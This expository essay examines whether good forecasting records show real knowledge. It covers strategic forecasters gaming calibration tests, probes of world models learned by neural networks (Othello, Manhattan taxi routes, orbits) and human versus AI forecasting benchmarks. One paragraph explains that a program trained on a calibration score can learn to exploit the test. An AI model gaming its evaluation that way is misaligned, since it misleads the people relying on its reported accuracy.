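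This test violates the weak prequential principle, under which only the issued forecasts and the outcomes count. For example, a second theory could match Laplace's rule until there have been 100 dry days in a row, and then give rain a probability of zero forever. For this theory, $t$ is 50 instead of 99. If the first rain comes after 60 dry days, the tester rejects the second theory but not Laplace's rule, although both have issued the same forecasts. The forecasts a theory would have issued under other outcomes prevent the forecaster from making up its theory as it goes along, though Dawid wanted to ignore them.

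Olszewski and Sandroni conclude that their result "poses a difficulty for the prequential principle", at least when forecasters may be strategic. They don't claim that an ignorant forecaster will probably fail their own test, or that a theory that passes it must be close to the truth, and they aren't confident that anyone should use it.

The most serious problem is that data are finite. The test can reject a theory after finitely many days, but nobody can say in advance how many. If the tester has to reach a verdict by a fixed date, the forecaster can announce a theory whose $t$ falls after that date. With a 0.1% chance of rain each day, for example, $t$ is more than twelve years. Other tests would catch this theory if it rained often. But Olszewski and Sandroni proved that a strategic forecaster can pass any test with a deadline, even one that requires the whole theory, if the test rarely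 fails a forecaster with the right probabilities. So someone who has to choose a weather service by the end of the year can't rely on such a test to catch a forecaster who knows nothing.

A forecaster can be confident of passing a secret day-by-day test that the tester chooses at random if the forecaster knows the odds of each test being chosen. But no single strategy can pass every such test, so a forecaster who has no idea how the tester will choose has less reason to be confident.

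### Comparing forecasters with one another

A second forecaster can make up for some of what the tester doesn't know. *Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) proposes a test called *cross-calibration*, which groups together the occasions that received the same combination of forecasts. For example, if one economist gives a 40% chance that unemployment will rise in many months when another gives 30%, at least one of them must fail, by the same argument as for Jeffreys's law.

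A forecaster with the right probabilities is certain to pass this test, whatever the others do. A strategic forecaster tested alongside such an expert can pass only by staying close to the expert's forecasts on all but finitely many days. Both announce their forecasts at the same time, so the strategic forecaster would have to guess the expert's. If all the forecasters are strategic and don't coordinate their random choices, at most one can pass a stricter version of the test, except on a set of sequences that is small in a technical sense. Some forecasters with the right probabilities also fail the stricter version.

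"Small" here doesn't mean improbable. *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories* (Sandroni and Shmaya, 2013) uses the same idea of size and acknowledges that it doesn't give the odds of exposing an ignorant forecaster.

In 2008, Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein proposed comparing two forecasters by the likelihood ratio, which is the ratio of the probabilities they gave to the whole sequence of outcomes. If one forecaster has the right probabilities, the other is unlikely to win unless its forecasts are close to those probabilities on all but a fixed number of days, and that number is the same for every strategy. But if both forecasters are strategic, one of them still wins.

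The tester can't replace the expert with just any known theory. *Testable Forecasts* (Pomatto, 2019) describes a trick for beating one. If each day is either rainy or dry, there are 1,024 possible sequences of weather over ten days. The forecaster picks one at random and announces the known theory, changed only to give that sequence zero probability. Every other sequence now has a slightly higher probability than it has under the known theory, so the forecaster wins with probability 1,023/1,024. A tester who demands a large margin of victory would catch this trick, but would also fail an honest forecaster whenever the known theory was right.

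Someone who knows nothing about the weather can also outscore a miscalibrated expert, as long as they hear the expert's forecast first and correct it by a method Foster and Hart call *calibeating*. If the expert says 75% before every wet day and 25% before every dry day, a copier who corrects these forecasts will soon be saying 100% and 0%, and will have the better Brier score. Foster and Hart also show how to outscore several forecasters at once, and how to produce forecasts that are themselves calibrated, so that nobody can improve on them in the same way.

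The copier gets all its resolution from the expert. A strategic forecaster working alone can guarantee calibration but not resolution.

### When the tester knows something about the process

All these results allow the data to come from any process. A tester who knows something about the process can reject forecasts that don't fit that knowledge. Suppose everyone knows that a coin has a fixed bias, and a forecaster claims to know the bias. The tester asks for a single probability of heads and passes the forecaster if the share of heads in 1,000 tosses is within five percentage points of that number. Someone who knows the bias passes at least 99.8% of the time, and someone who guesses at random passes about 10% of the time.

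This protection disappears if forecasters may also average over the possible biases, as Alice did when she thought every bias equally likely. For this wider class of forecasts, Sandroni and Shmaya found a test that no strategic forecaster can game if the tosses go on forever, because the tester can eventually learn the exact bias from the share of heads. With finitely many tosses, a strategic forecaster can pass any test that rarely fails an honest one, no matter how accurately the tester can estimate the bias.

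Pomatto explains why the two cases differ. Someone who doesn't know which of the allowed processes is right can average over them. A tester with finite data can tell experts from ignorant forecasters if and only if some such average is far from every allowed process. Averaging over coins with fixed biases can give Laplace's rule, which doesn't describe any single coin, so a test is possible. If the averages are themselves allowed processes, the tester also has to pass honest forecasters who use them.

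Pomatto also proves that the best test of this kind compares the forecaster's likelihood with that of a suitable average. For example, over 1,000 tosses of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, someone who knows this rate should beat Laplace's rule by about 3 nats, while someone who guesses 60% should fall about 18 nats behind it. But the tester has to be right about which processes are possible, because an expert on any other process would have to misreport it or fail.

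### Contracts that only experts should accept

The tester can also use money to make ignorant forecasters drop out. Olszewski and Sandroni suggest paying everyone who takes the test and imposing a larger penalty on those who fail. An ignorant forecaster will accept this deal if it can be confident of passing by gaming the test. If the test can't be gamed, an ignorant forecaster that judges the deal by its worst case will decline, though a more optimistic one might not.

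*Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2026) shows that if experts know more than other people at the start but can't learn anything further, any contract that attracts all the experts also attracts an ignorant person, whatever that person believes. This is because experts in the model may themselves be unsure about the probabilities.

They then treat expertise as the ability to find things out. Suppose a drug trial will either succeed or fail. One model gives success a probability of 75%, another gives it 25%, and one of the two is right. The forecaster receives £450 and names the outcome they think less likely, but pays £1,000 if that outcome occurs. An ignorant person who thinks the chances are even expects to lose £50, and declines. An expert with the same opinion can run a £50 pilot study that identifies the right model 75% of the time. This cuts the probability of paying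 the penalty from 50% to 37.5%, so the expert expects to gain £25.

An ignorant person who is wrongly confident that the trial will fail will still accept the contract. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that no contract acceptable to every expert can deter every ignorant person, so this approach mainly screens out people who know they are ignorant.

### Good news for forecasters

The same theorems are encouraging for people who make forecasts. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) surveys methods that make forecasts by correcting past mistakes, without assuming anything about the future. In Perdomo and Recht's view, a forecaster should decide what to predict based on how it will be scored.

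In their simplest example, the only test is whether the forecasts add up to the number of wet days. A forecaster can say 0% on the first day, and after that 100% if it rained the day before and 0% if it didn't. The two totals never differ by more than one. If someone correctly says 50% for each of 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, the total of the forecasts typically differs from the number of heads by about 50. Vovk (2006), in *Defensive forecasting and competitive on-line prediction*, remarks that the first method does much better on this test than the true probabilities. A tester could treat such close agreement as a warning sign, or look at the Brier score, where lower is better. For the coin, it would be about 0.5 with the first method and 0.25 with the true probabilities.

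Defensive forecasters often don't need to randomise. If the gambler's bets change without sudden jumps as the forecast changes, the forecaster can look for a probability at which the gambler would bet nothing and announce it. If the gambler would buy tickets at every price, the forecaster says 100%, and if the gambler would sell at every price, the forecaster says 0%. The gambler can't make money in any of these cases. This works even against Dawid's contrary weather. Forecasts of 49.9% and 50.1% are both badly wrong there, but a gambler who has to treat them almost alike can't profit much from the difference.

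Forecasts made in this way can be useful. Foster and Hart proved that calibrated forecasts are also calibrated under every bounded proper scoring rule, and that people who act on them have no regrets in the sense that, in the long run, they couldn't have done better by always responding differently to one of the forecasts. This would apply to a gardener who covers the plants whenever the forecast chance of frost is above 5%. Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Defensive Boosting for Online Probabilistic Forecasting*, guarantee a Brier score on every sequence that is competitive with the best predictor in a chosen class. A forecaster who knows nothing can therefore do about as well as the best of a given set of rivals, but isn't guaranteed to clearly beat them all.

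Vovk warns that good forecasts may not be enough when the forecaster's decisions affect the outcome. In his example, Nature always copies the decision-maker, who believes that Nature always plays 0. The decision-maker therefore plays 0, the best reply to 0, and Nature does the same, so every forecast comes true. The result is a loss of 1 in every round. Playing 1 would bring no loss, but the decision-maker never tries it.

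### Systems that were not designed to pass

These theorems prove that an ignorant forecaster can pass, but not that ignorant forecasters usually do. The methods above require a forecaster to know the test and, in most cases, to see each outcome before making the next forecast. A tide table printed in December can't be adjusted as later tides come in, so if it is still accurate in March, the calculations behind it were probably good. Feinberg and Stewart proved that a forecaster who follows a fixed rule without randomising is calibrated only on a small set of sequences, in the same technical sense of "small". But a forecaster can still pass a coarse test by accident, as Laplace's rule does on alternating weather.

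A program is harder to judge if developers have trained it on its score. Training favours whatever improves the score, so the program can learn to exploit the test without any intention to cheat. If the score measures only calibration, the program may learn to give long-run frequencies as its forecasts, or to offset its past errors if it has access to them. Developers can also adjust its probabilities afterwards to match the observed frequencies. In these cases, good calibration is very weak evidence that the program has much information about the events.

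Training on the Brier or logarithmic score is less open to this problem, because these scores also reward resolution. If the developers stop changing the program before the test and show it no outcomes during the test, it can't correct its errors as it goes. Good resolution over many separate events then shows that the program has learned some real regularity, though perhaps a superficial one, if no answers have leaked.

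Testers can learn more by including tests that the developers didn't train for, such as calibration on unusual groups of days. They could write these tests down and seal them in an envelope before the first forecast. This would fix the tests in advance, as Cournot's principle requires, without letting anyone prepare for them.

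## Experiments that compare prediction with knowledge of a known world

Researchers can test how much a good forecasting record proves in a world they understand completely, such as a board game. They train a neural network to predict what comes next without telling it the rules, then check by another method whether it has learned them. If networks that predict well have usually learned the rules, a good record is strong evidence of an accurate model. The results so far are mixed, and researchers disagree about whether the cause is the networks or the tests.

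### Othello

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Working out which moves are legal therefore requires knowing where the discs are and what colour each one is now.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from Othello games. Each of the 60 squares a player can choose was a separate symbol. The lists did not show the board, the arrangement of squares in a grid or the two disc colours. After training on 20 million random games, the model's top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. A network trained on a much smaller set of championship games predicted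 illegal moves 5% of the time. To rule out memorisation, the researchers also trained a network on data that excluded every game with one particular opening move, which removed a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was 0.02%.

They used *probes* to look for the board inside the network. A probe is a small second network that learns to work out from the first network's internal signals whether each square is empty, black or white. Guessing "empty" for every square is wrong about 47% of the time. The best probe was wrong 1.7% of the time, while probes of the same kind on an untrained network were wrong about 25% of the time. This comparison matters because a powerful probe might work out some of the board from the moves by itself.

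A probe can find information that the network never uses, so Li and colleagues changed the network's internal signals until the probe classified a white disc as black. The network's predictions shifted towards the moves that would be legal on the altered board, which suggests that the network was using this information.

Simple probes, which only add up the network's internal signals with fixed weights, were wrong more than 20% of the time. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that simple probes work much better when they test whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, instead of whether it is black. A tester who looks for the wrong property can therefore miss something a network has learned. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language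 models on Othello and concluded that all of them had learned the layout of the board.

Another group, writing on the forum LessWrong in 2024, examined how Othello-GPT works out the board and found a "bag of heuristics", meaning many separate rules of thumb instead of one coherent procedure. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) cites that work in describing the network's world model as fragmented, and warns that probes can make a faulty world model look sound. These findings are compatible with the earlier ones, because a network can work out the board correctly nearly all the time using shortcuts that may fail in positions unlike those in its training data.

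### Directions through Manhattan

Counting legal moves is a weak test of whether a network knows the state of a game. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, give the example of a simplified Connect-4, in which players drop discs into seven columns until all the columns are full. A move is illegal only if its column is full. Suppose each column can hold 1,000 discs, and a network always gives each column a one-in-seven chance. Its predictions are legal in more than 99% of possible positions, though it has no information about the board.

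The likelihood ratio would be a better score here than the average. If the players choose at random among the open columns, then once a column is full, a model that keeps track of the discs gives every actual move at least 7/6 times as much probability as the model that doesn't. After a hundred such moves, the likelihood ratio is at least about five million to one in favour of the model that keeps track, even if the two have almost the same average score over 7,000 moves.

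Two positions can allow the same next moves and differ only in what becomes possible much later, so a tester has to compare longer sequences of moves. Vafa and colleagues proved that a network has the structure of such a world exactly right if and only if it allows exactly the legal next moves after every possible sequence. Their Connect-4 example shows that almost perfect predictions don't guarantee an almost correct structure.

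They therefore proposed two further tests, *compression* and *distinction*. Compression tests whether a network allows the same continuations after two routes that lead to the same place. When the routes lead to different places, distinction tests whether the network allows the continuations that are possible from only one of them.

The researchers applied their new tests to networks trained on taxi journeys in Manhattan, where the true map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. The networks learned from lists of turns such as "east, north". They chose a possible next turn nearly 100% of the time and usually found the shortest route between two points, but did badly on the new tests. When the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by a network's routes, it had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers above other streets. The networks' navigation also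 failed when the researchers forced them to take detours.

Two later teams trained such networks for longer. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, trained on random journeys and went through the data six times instead of once. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, trained on shortest routes and went through the data 30 times. The table shows their results for ordinary networks trained to predict the next turn.

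| Training journeys | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, with detours | Compression (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random (Teoh and colleagues) | 97% | 85%, with 75% of turns replaced | 0.65 |
| Shortest (Zhong and colleagues) | 99% | 69%, with a 1% chance of replacing each turn | 0.11 |

The network with the slightly better record on ordinary journeys was much worse at handling detours. The training journeys probably explain much of this difference, because a network that sees only shortest routes never learns what to do after a wrong turn, while random journeys include many wrong turns. The teams measured compression differently, so those scores are only roughly comparable. Teoh and colleagues also trained a network to predict both the next turn and its own next internal state. Its compression score rose to 0.71, it completed 95% of the journeys with detours, and the errors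 in its reconstructed map were sparse and mostly local.

A network sometimes contains more of the right structure than its predictions suggest. In *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models*, Núñez-Molina, Gómez and Geffner (2025) trained networks to predict which actions are possible in small planning problems, such as stacking eight blocks with a gripper. A standard network correctly classified over 99% of its training sequences, which had up to 50 actions, but only 24% of new sequences with up to 200. This measure is strict because one mistake makes the whole sequence count as wrong.

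The researchers then had the same network predict which facts were true at each step of the short sequences, for example whether a block had nothing on top of it. They used the most common answers to write rules for what each action requires and changes. An ordinary planning program that used these rules solved every test problem with the blocks. Using the most common answers removed most of the network's occasional errors, which had ruined its long sequences. But the researchers had helped the network a lot by supplying the list of facts and including in the training sequences which facts were true at the start and the end.

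### Orbits without gravity

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler predicted the positions of the planets by treating their orbits as ellipses. Isaac Newton later derived those ellipses from laws of motion and gravity that also apply to many other problems. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) investigates whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's laws.

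Researchers simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one sun and up to ten planets, and trained a network to predict the planets' next positions. Its predictions were extremely accurate, even for solar systems it had not seen. One step ahead, its average squared error was about 1/6,000 of the error from forecasting that the planets would not move.

They then trained the network a little further, to give the gravitational force on a planet. By Newton's law, this is proportional to

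$$\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and the sun and $r$ is the distance between them. For our own solar system, they provided the true force at 1% of the points, and the network's answers for the other points were poor. They also trained it on thousands of simulated systems and used a program to search for the formula that best fitted its answers. From five samples they got five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. One was $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't depend on distance at all.

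A planet's path reveals almost nothing about the planet's own mass, because a heavier planet is pulled harder but is also harder to move. A network given only positions therefore can't calculate the force. To compensate, the researchers included two true forces from each test system in the further training, after which only the changing distance matters. A simple method that used the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law from all five samples. This confirms that the search for a formula worked, but the simple method had an advantage over the network because it didn't have to infer the masses. In a further experiment with pairs of bodies closer in mass, the network's answers still didn't follow Newton's law.

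### The inductive bias probe

Vafa and colleagues also devised a more general test, the *inductive bias probe*. A network trained on very little data has to generalise, and the probe uses the way it does so to find out which situations the network treats as alike. For Othello, the test works as follows.

1. Choose the state that the network ought to keep track of, which here is the board.
2. Toss a coin to give each board a label, 0 or 1. The labels mean nothing, but all games that lead to the same board get the same label.
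3. Train a copy of the network briefly on 100 labelled games.
4. Have the copy label some other games.
5. Repeat this 100 times, each time with new labels and a fresh copy of the original network.
6. Compare the answers for pairs of games. Two games that lead to the same board should always get the same label. Two that lead to different boards should get different labels about half the time.

A board that wasn't among the 100 examples has no correct label, so the test measures only whether the answers depend on the board. For orbits, the state is the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, and the labels are numbers calculated from it. The researchers compare the network with a method that is given the state directly. The orbit network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

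The Othello networks also did poorly. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, scored 0.70 out of 1 on games with the same board and 0.62 on games with different boards, though 99.9% of its predicted moves were legal. The networks were especially likely to confuse boards that allow the same next moves. When the researchers trained a network to reproduce the board, it often got the board wrong but the set of legal moves exactly right. It seems to have learned little about the board beyond what it needed to predict the next move.

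I would interpret the scores cautiously. An untrained transformer got 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to predict Othello moves did not improve the network's scores. Yet the trained network was much better at learning to judge which colour had more discs, with 96% accuracy against 75% for the untrained one. Across all the networks, those that did better on the probe tended to do better on tasks of this kind, but the probe evidently missed some of what the transformer had learned.

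Vafa and colleagues also tested three language models that were among the best in 2025. They gave each model a planet's path and the force at ten of its 450 points, without saying that the numbers were forces, and asked for the other 440 numbers. Most of the answers were poor. The test covered only five solar systems, and those models are no longer among the best.

### Kepler's network and Newton's network

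Liu and colleagues traced the missing force to how Vafa and colleagues had set up the orbit network. The setup divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate symbol, like a word. Neighbouring bins started out unrelated, so the network had to learn from the data which ones were close together, and it only partly succeeded. The best simple reading of its internal signals explained 86% of the variation in position, but a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. A network that represents distances inaccurately is unlikely to learn a force that depends on distance.

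More data helps with this, and so does using fewer bins. In a simpler experiment with a point moving back and forth along a line, the share of the variation left unexplained was roughly

$$0.52\,D^{-1.15}\,V^{1.33},$$

where $D$ is the number of symbols in the training data and $V$ is the number of bins. Doubling the data cut the unexplained share by about 55%, and halving the number of bins cut it by about 60%. With too few bins, though, the forecasts become too coarse.

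Liu and colleagues also tried giving the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. This keeps nearby positions close together, but it lets small errors accumulate when the network forecasts many steps ahead, because each forecast builds on earlier ones. Eventually the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies off into space. Vafa and colleagues had found that numbers worked less well than bins, perhaps for this reason. Liu and colleagues fixed the problem by adding random errors to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to handle them. With the right amount of noise, numbers gave better forecasts than bins for every amount of training data they tried.

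Even then, the network's internal signals matched Kepler's description better than Newton's. This result changed with the number of past positions the network could see. The table shows how much of the variation in each quantity a simple probe could explain.

| Past positions available | Dimensions of the ellipse | Gravitational force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.8% | about 90% |
| 2 | about 90% | 99.9% |

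Two positions are enough for Newton's approach because, over a short interval $\Delta t$,

$$\vec r_{t+1} \approx 2\vec r_t - \vec r_{t-1} + (\Delta t)^2\,\vec a(\vec r_t).$$

Here $\vec r_t$ is the planet's position at step $t$, and $\vec a$ is its acceleration due to gravity. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last term bends the path towards the sun. A network given only two positions has no long arc to fit an ellipse to.

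The appearance of the force is less impressive than it sounds, because any network that forecasts accurately from two positions has to compute something very close to it. The acceleration is roughly the gap between the next position and a straight-line extrapolation from those two, divided by $(\Delta t)^2$. The remedy also works only because all the suns in Liu and colleagues' simulations had the same mass. In the original experiment, the suns' masses varied by a factor of ten, so the network would need at least three positions to work out how strongly a particular sun pulls.

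The network given 100 positions also made better forecasts than the one given two, because a longer record makes it less sensitive to noise. A tester who chose between them by their forecasts would therefore pick the network that fits ellipses over the one that represents forces. Ellipses are accurate for a planet that nothing disturbs. But if a passing star pulled the planet off course, an ellipse fitted to its old path would no longer describe its motion, while Newton's law would still apply once the star's pull was included.

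Liu and colleagues conclude that prediction is "necessary but not sufficient" for a world model. They speculate that a network that has learned the mechanism will do better in situations outside its training data.

### Steps that follow from a rule

Detkov and Thomson (2026), in *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, built artificial worlds in which a network's predictions show whether it has learned a rule. Each of these *monoid worlds* has 1,024 numbered states and actions that lead from one state to another. The name comes from the mathematical term for a collection of actions that can be carried out one after another. In one world, "right" always undoes "left", but the connections are otherwise random. If left leads from state 2 to state 1, then right must lead from state 1 to state 2, even if the network has never seen that step. They trained networks on 95% of the steps and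 tested them on the other 5%, all of which followed from the rule and the training steps.

They first trained the network in an ordinary way on paths of two actions, giving it the current state and having it predict the next one. The network learned all the steps in its training data but got only 0.4% of the missing steps right, which is no better than guessing. Larger networks, larger worlds and longer training made no difference. This makes sense because a network that is always given the current state can memorise each step separately, and nothing in this training requires it to learn that one step implies another.

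Detkov and Thomson then used the same paths but hid the state in the middle, so that the network had to predict where two actions in a row would lead. Accuracy on the missing steps rose to an average of 96% for three kinds of rule:

- one action undoes another;
- two actions can be done in either order;
- two actions in a row are equivalent to a third, as the parent of a parent is a grandparent.

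The improved networks still had trouble when one inference depended on another. In worlds where two actions can be done in either order, some missing steps can be inferred directly from the training data, and others only after inferring another missing step. Accuracy was 95% when one round of inference was enough, 49% when two were needed, 15% for three and 5% for four. Training on paths of four actions raised accuracy for two rounds to 95%. But no version learned that repeating an action three, four or five times leads back to the start, even when the training paths were long enough to include the whole cycle.

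The training method also mattered in more realistic settings. In a simulated 3D environment, networks predicted what a moving agent would see next. Hiding the intermediate views raised accuracy on unseen moves from 50% to 83% where the agent could undo a step, and from 51% to 93% where it could take two steps in either order. Ordinary training did only slightly better than simply shifting the picture, which scored 41% and 44%. The researchers also trained language models on facts about renamed people. After training on sentences such as "Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera", the models filled in only about 1% of missing relationships correctly. When the sentences left out the person in the middle, as in "Dana's parent's parent is Vera", the models got 73% of the missing grandparents right. They didn't learn to infer a person's children from facts about parents with either wording.

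The training data contained enough evidence for the rule, since the networks that couldn't see the middle state found it in the same paths as the networks that failed. The missing steps still don't follow from the data alone, because no data can exclude exceptions in exactly the places the networks weren't shown, just as emeralds might turn out to be grue. But the failed networks' mistakes weren't cautious. In 64% of them, the network predicted that the action would lead wherever a different action led, as if the two were the same, although the training data contradicted this at almost every state.

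### Disturbing a weather model

Weather is much more complicated than these artificial worlds, but meteorologists know enough physics to say how the atmosphere should respond to some simple disturbances. Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, used this knowledge to test Pangu-Weather, a neural network trained on past weather. Such networks can forecast about as well as the physics-based models that weather services run.

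Hakim and Masanam carried out four classic experiments that were unlike anything in the network's training data. They started from steady, average conditions, added a local disturbance and observed how its effects spread. In one experiment, they added a constant source of heat in the tropics. Theory predicts a particular pattern of wind and pressure around the heat, called the Matsuno–Gill response, and large waves that spread out of the tropics. The network produced both. They concluded that its physics was realistic in all four experiments, and suggested using it to try out ideas before running computationally demanding physics-based models.

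This is good evidence that Pangu-Weather does more than repeat old weather patterns. The experiment is also closer to a test of interventions than an ordinary forecast, because the researchers added heat that the real atmosphere didn't have. But a network could respond realistically to these disturbances and still be wrong about other unusual conditions, such as a storm stronger than any in its training data.

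### Did prediction fail, or was the test too narrow?

Networks with absurd street maps and nonsensical laws of gravity had almost perfect records because the tests were too narrow, not because prediction can't reveal such faults. Most of those records came from questions very similar to the training data. The taxi networks would have done much worse if the test had included journeys with detours. Detkov and Thomson's networks correctly predicted every step they had been shown, but asking them to predict new steps was enough to reveal their faults. The compression test also uses only a network's predictions, made after pairs of routes that the tester has chosen. An overall count of ones was similarly too narrow to show that Laplace's rule fails on an alternating sequence.

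Such tests are harder to run on a forecaster in the real world. The researchers knew which questions to ask because they had the true map or rule, and they could force detours. A tester without the map might run thousands of ordinary journeys and never discover that the forecaster's model is wrong.

Looking inside the network can't reliably replace asking better questions. Simple probes missed much of the Othello board because they were trained to detect black and white discs, and finding the board with a probe can't show that the network uses it. The tester also has to know what to look for, a limitation Liu and colleagues acknowledge in their own search for forces.

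The results of the orbit experiments are harder to attribute to narrow questions. Kepler's ellipses and Newton's law give the same forecasts for a planet that nothing disturbs, so asking more varied questions about ordinary orbits wouldn't distinguish between them. The network also never observes force, and a follower of de Finetti might not mind if the network doesn't represent it, as long as its forecasts are right. The most direct test of whether the missing force matters would be to push a simulated planet off course and check the network's next forecasts, but neither team reports trying this.

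## What records of real forecasts show about people and AI systems

Researchers who test a network on Othello or simulated orbits can compare its predictions with rules they already know. Nobody has such rules for elections, wars or rain in Chicago, so a record of forecasts and outcomes may be the only evidence available.

The Chicago forecaster whose record impressed Davis made 2,820 twelve-hour forecasts between 1972 and 1976. Davis shows them in a *reliability diagram*, which plots how often it rained against the stated probability. A well-calibrated forecaster's points lie close to the diagonal. Weather forecasters often round to the nearest 10%, which allows eleven different forecasts. If this one had used all eleven equally often, each point would represent about 256 forecasts, and chance would typically move it by no more than about three percentage points.

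Points close to the diagonal and spread across the scale also show resolution, which someone who knows nothing about the weather can't guarantee. But they don't show how the forecaster achieved it. Davis notes that some weather forecasts come from models of the physics and others from searching for past days that resemble today, and either method could produce points on the diagonal.

### Tetlock's experts and superforecasters

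Rain forecasters answer the same question every day and soon learn the result, but political experts rarely do either. In the 1980s the American psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going. He collected predictions that could be checked and waited to see which came true (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*).

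Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports a study in which 284 experts made tens of thousands of forecasts. They typically gave probabilities to three possible outcomes, such as a country's defence spending rising, falling or staying about the same. Specialists did barely better than "dart-throwing chimps", Tetlock's name for forecasters who treat the outcomes as equally likely. An expert's way of thinking predicted accuracy better than credentials did. Experts who drew on many ideas and doubted their own conclusions ("foxes") were more accurate than those who explained everything with one big theory ("hedgehogs").

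The experts presumably knew far more about Soviet politics than most people, but their understanding evidently didn't give them a good forecasting record. Such a record may not require a deep understanding of a subject either.

From 2011, Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers recruited thousands of volunteers for a forecasting tournament funded by an American intelligence research agency. They called the most accurate 2% each year *superforecasters*. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner report that about 70% of superforecasters kept that rank the following year, compared with the 2% or so expected if the ranking had been pure luck. The best predictor of accuracy was a commitment to revising one's beliefs and improving, which was roughly three times as strong as intelligence.

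### AI systems on ForecastBench

Tetlock is now president of the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a test of AI forecasters called ForecastBench. Each round has 500 questions, half of which are *dataset questions* that a program generates from series such as share prices and counts of armed conflicts. The other half are *market questions*, taken from prediction markets and forecasting websites. In the first results, from *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024), the best language models did about as well as the median forecast from a survey of the public and significantly worse than the superforecasters' median forecast.

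By July 2026 the gap had almost closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system, from Cassi AI, had a *p*-value of 0.41, meaning that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, luck would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about 41% of the time. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind had *p*-values between 0.14 and 0.16. These results don't prove equality, because a test with too few questions would also fail to find a difference, and the Institute wrote only that parity was likely.

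ForecastBench turns the average Brier loss into an index:

$$\text{index} = 100\left(1-\sqrt{\text{loss}}\right).$$

Someone who always says 50% has a loss of 0.25 and an index of 50, and someone who is always certain and right has an index of 100. Harford gives 68.9 for the superforecasters, 68.8 for the best specialised AI systems, 62.8 for ordinary people and just over 61 for language models with no special tuning. An index of 68.9 corresponds to a typical error of about 31 percentage points. Harford calls such a score "a lot better than guesswork and a lot worse than omniscience". Some of the error is unavoidable, but nobody knows how much.

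The superforecasters answered their questions once, in July 2024, and the AI systems have answered different ones since, so ForecastBench adjusts scores for difficulty. On market questions, it takes the forecaster's Brier loss and subtracts that of the market price on the day the forecasts were due. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the published data, gives the superforecasters' loss on these questions as 0.0830 and the market's as 0.1003, for an adjusted score of −0.0173. ForecastBench then adds back the average difficulty of all its market questions to produce an index. That average rose during 2026, so the superforecasters' index on these questions fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts and results had hardly changed.

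Only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had been settled by then, compared with 521 dataset questions. Each type of question makes up half of the overall score, so one market question counts about nine times as much as one dataset question.

### Professionals against bots

The forecasting website Metaculus runs a more direct comparison, called FutureEval, in which people and AI systems answer the same questions at nearly the same time. *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the method used between January and April 2026. Developers and Metaculus entered 173 bots, which answered 297 questions that counted. Ten professional forecasters, chosen for their records on the site, answered 99 of them. Metaculus hid their forecasts so the bots couldn't copy them. It picked the ten bots for the opposing team by their results on the other questions, so that lucky answers on the 99 couldn't get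 a bot onto the team.

For a yes-or-no question, each team's forecast is the median of its members' probabilities. The head-to-head score is

$$100 \times \ln\frac{\text{bots' probability for what happened}}{\text{professionals' probability for what happened}},$$

which is the difference between the teams' logarithmic scores, multiplied by 100. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots averaged −20.03, meaning that they typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the professionals did. In the summer of 2026, Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports an average of −0.26, a difference of about a quarter of one per cent.

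| Season | Bots' average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | about −6.6 to 6.0 |

The last interval follows approximately from Wilson's *p*-value of 0.935. The professionals were narrowly ahead, but the bots' true skill could have been several points better or worse than theirs. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot in the summer.

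AI systems have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to everyone. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that bots held five of the top ten places in the summer Cup, including first, on 20 August 2026. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported that an AI went on to win, for the first time. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, compares such successes to exhibition results. A Cup has only about fifty questions, and Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, thinks luck plays a large part.

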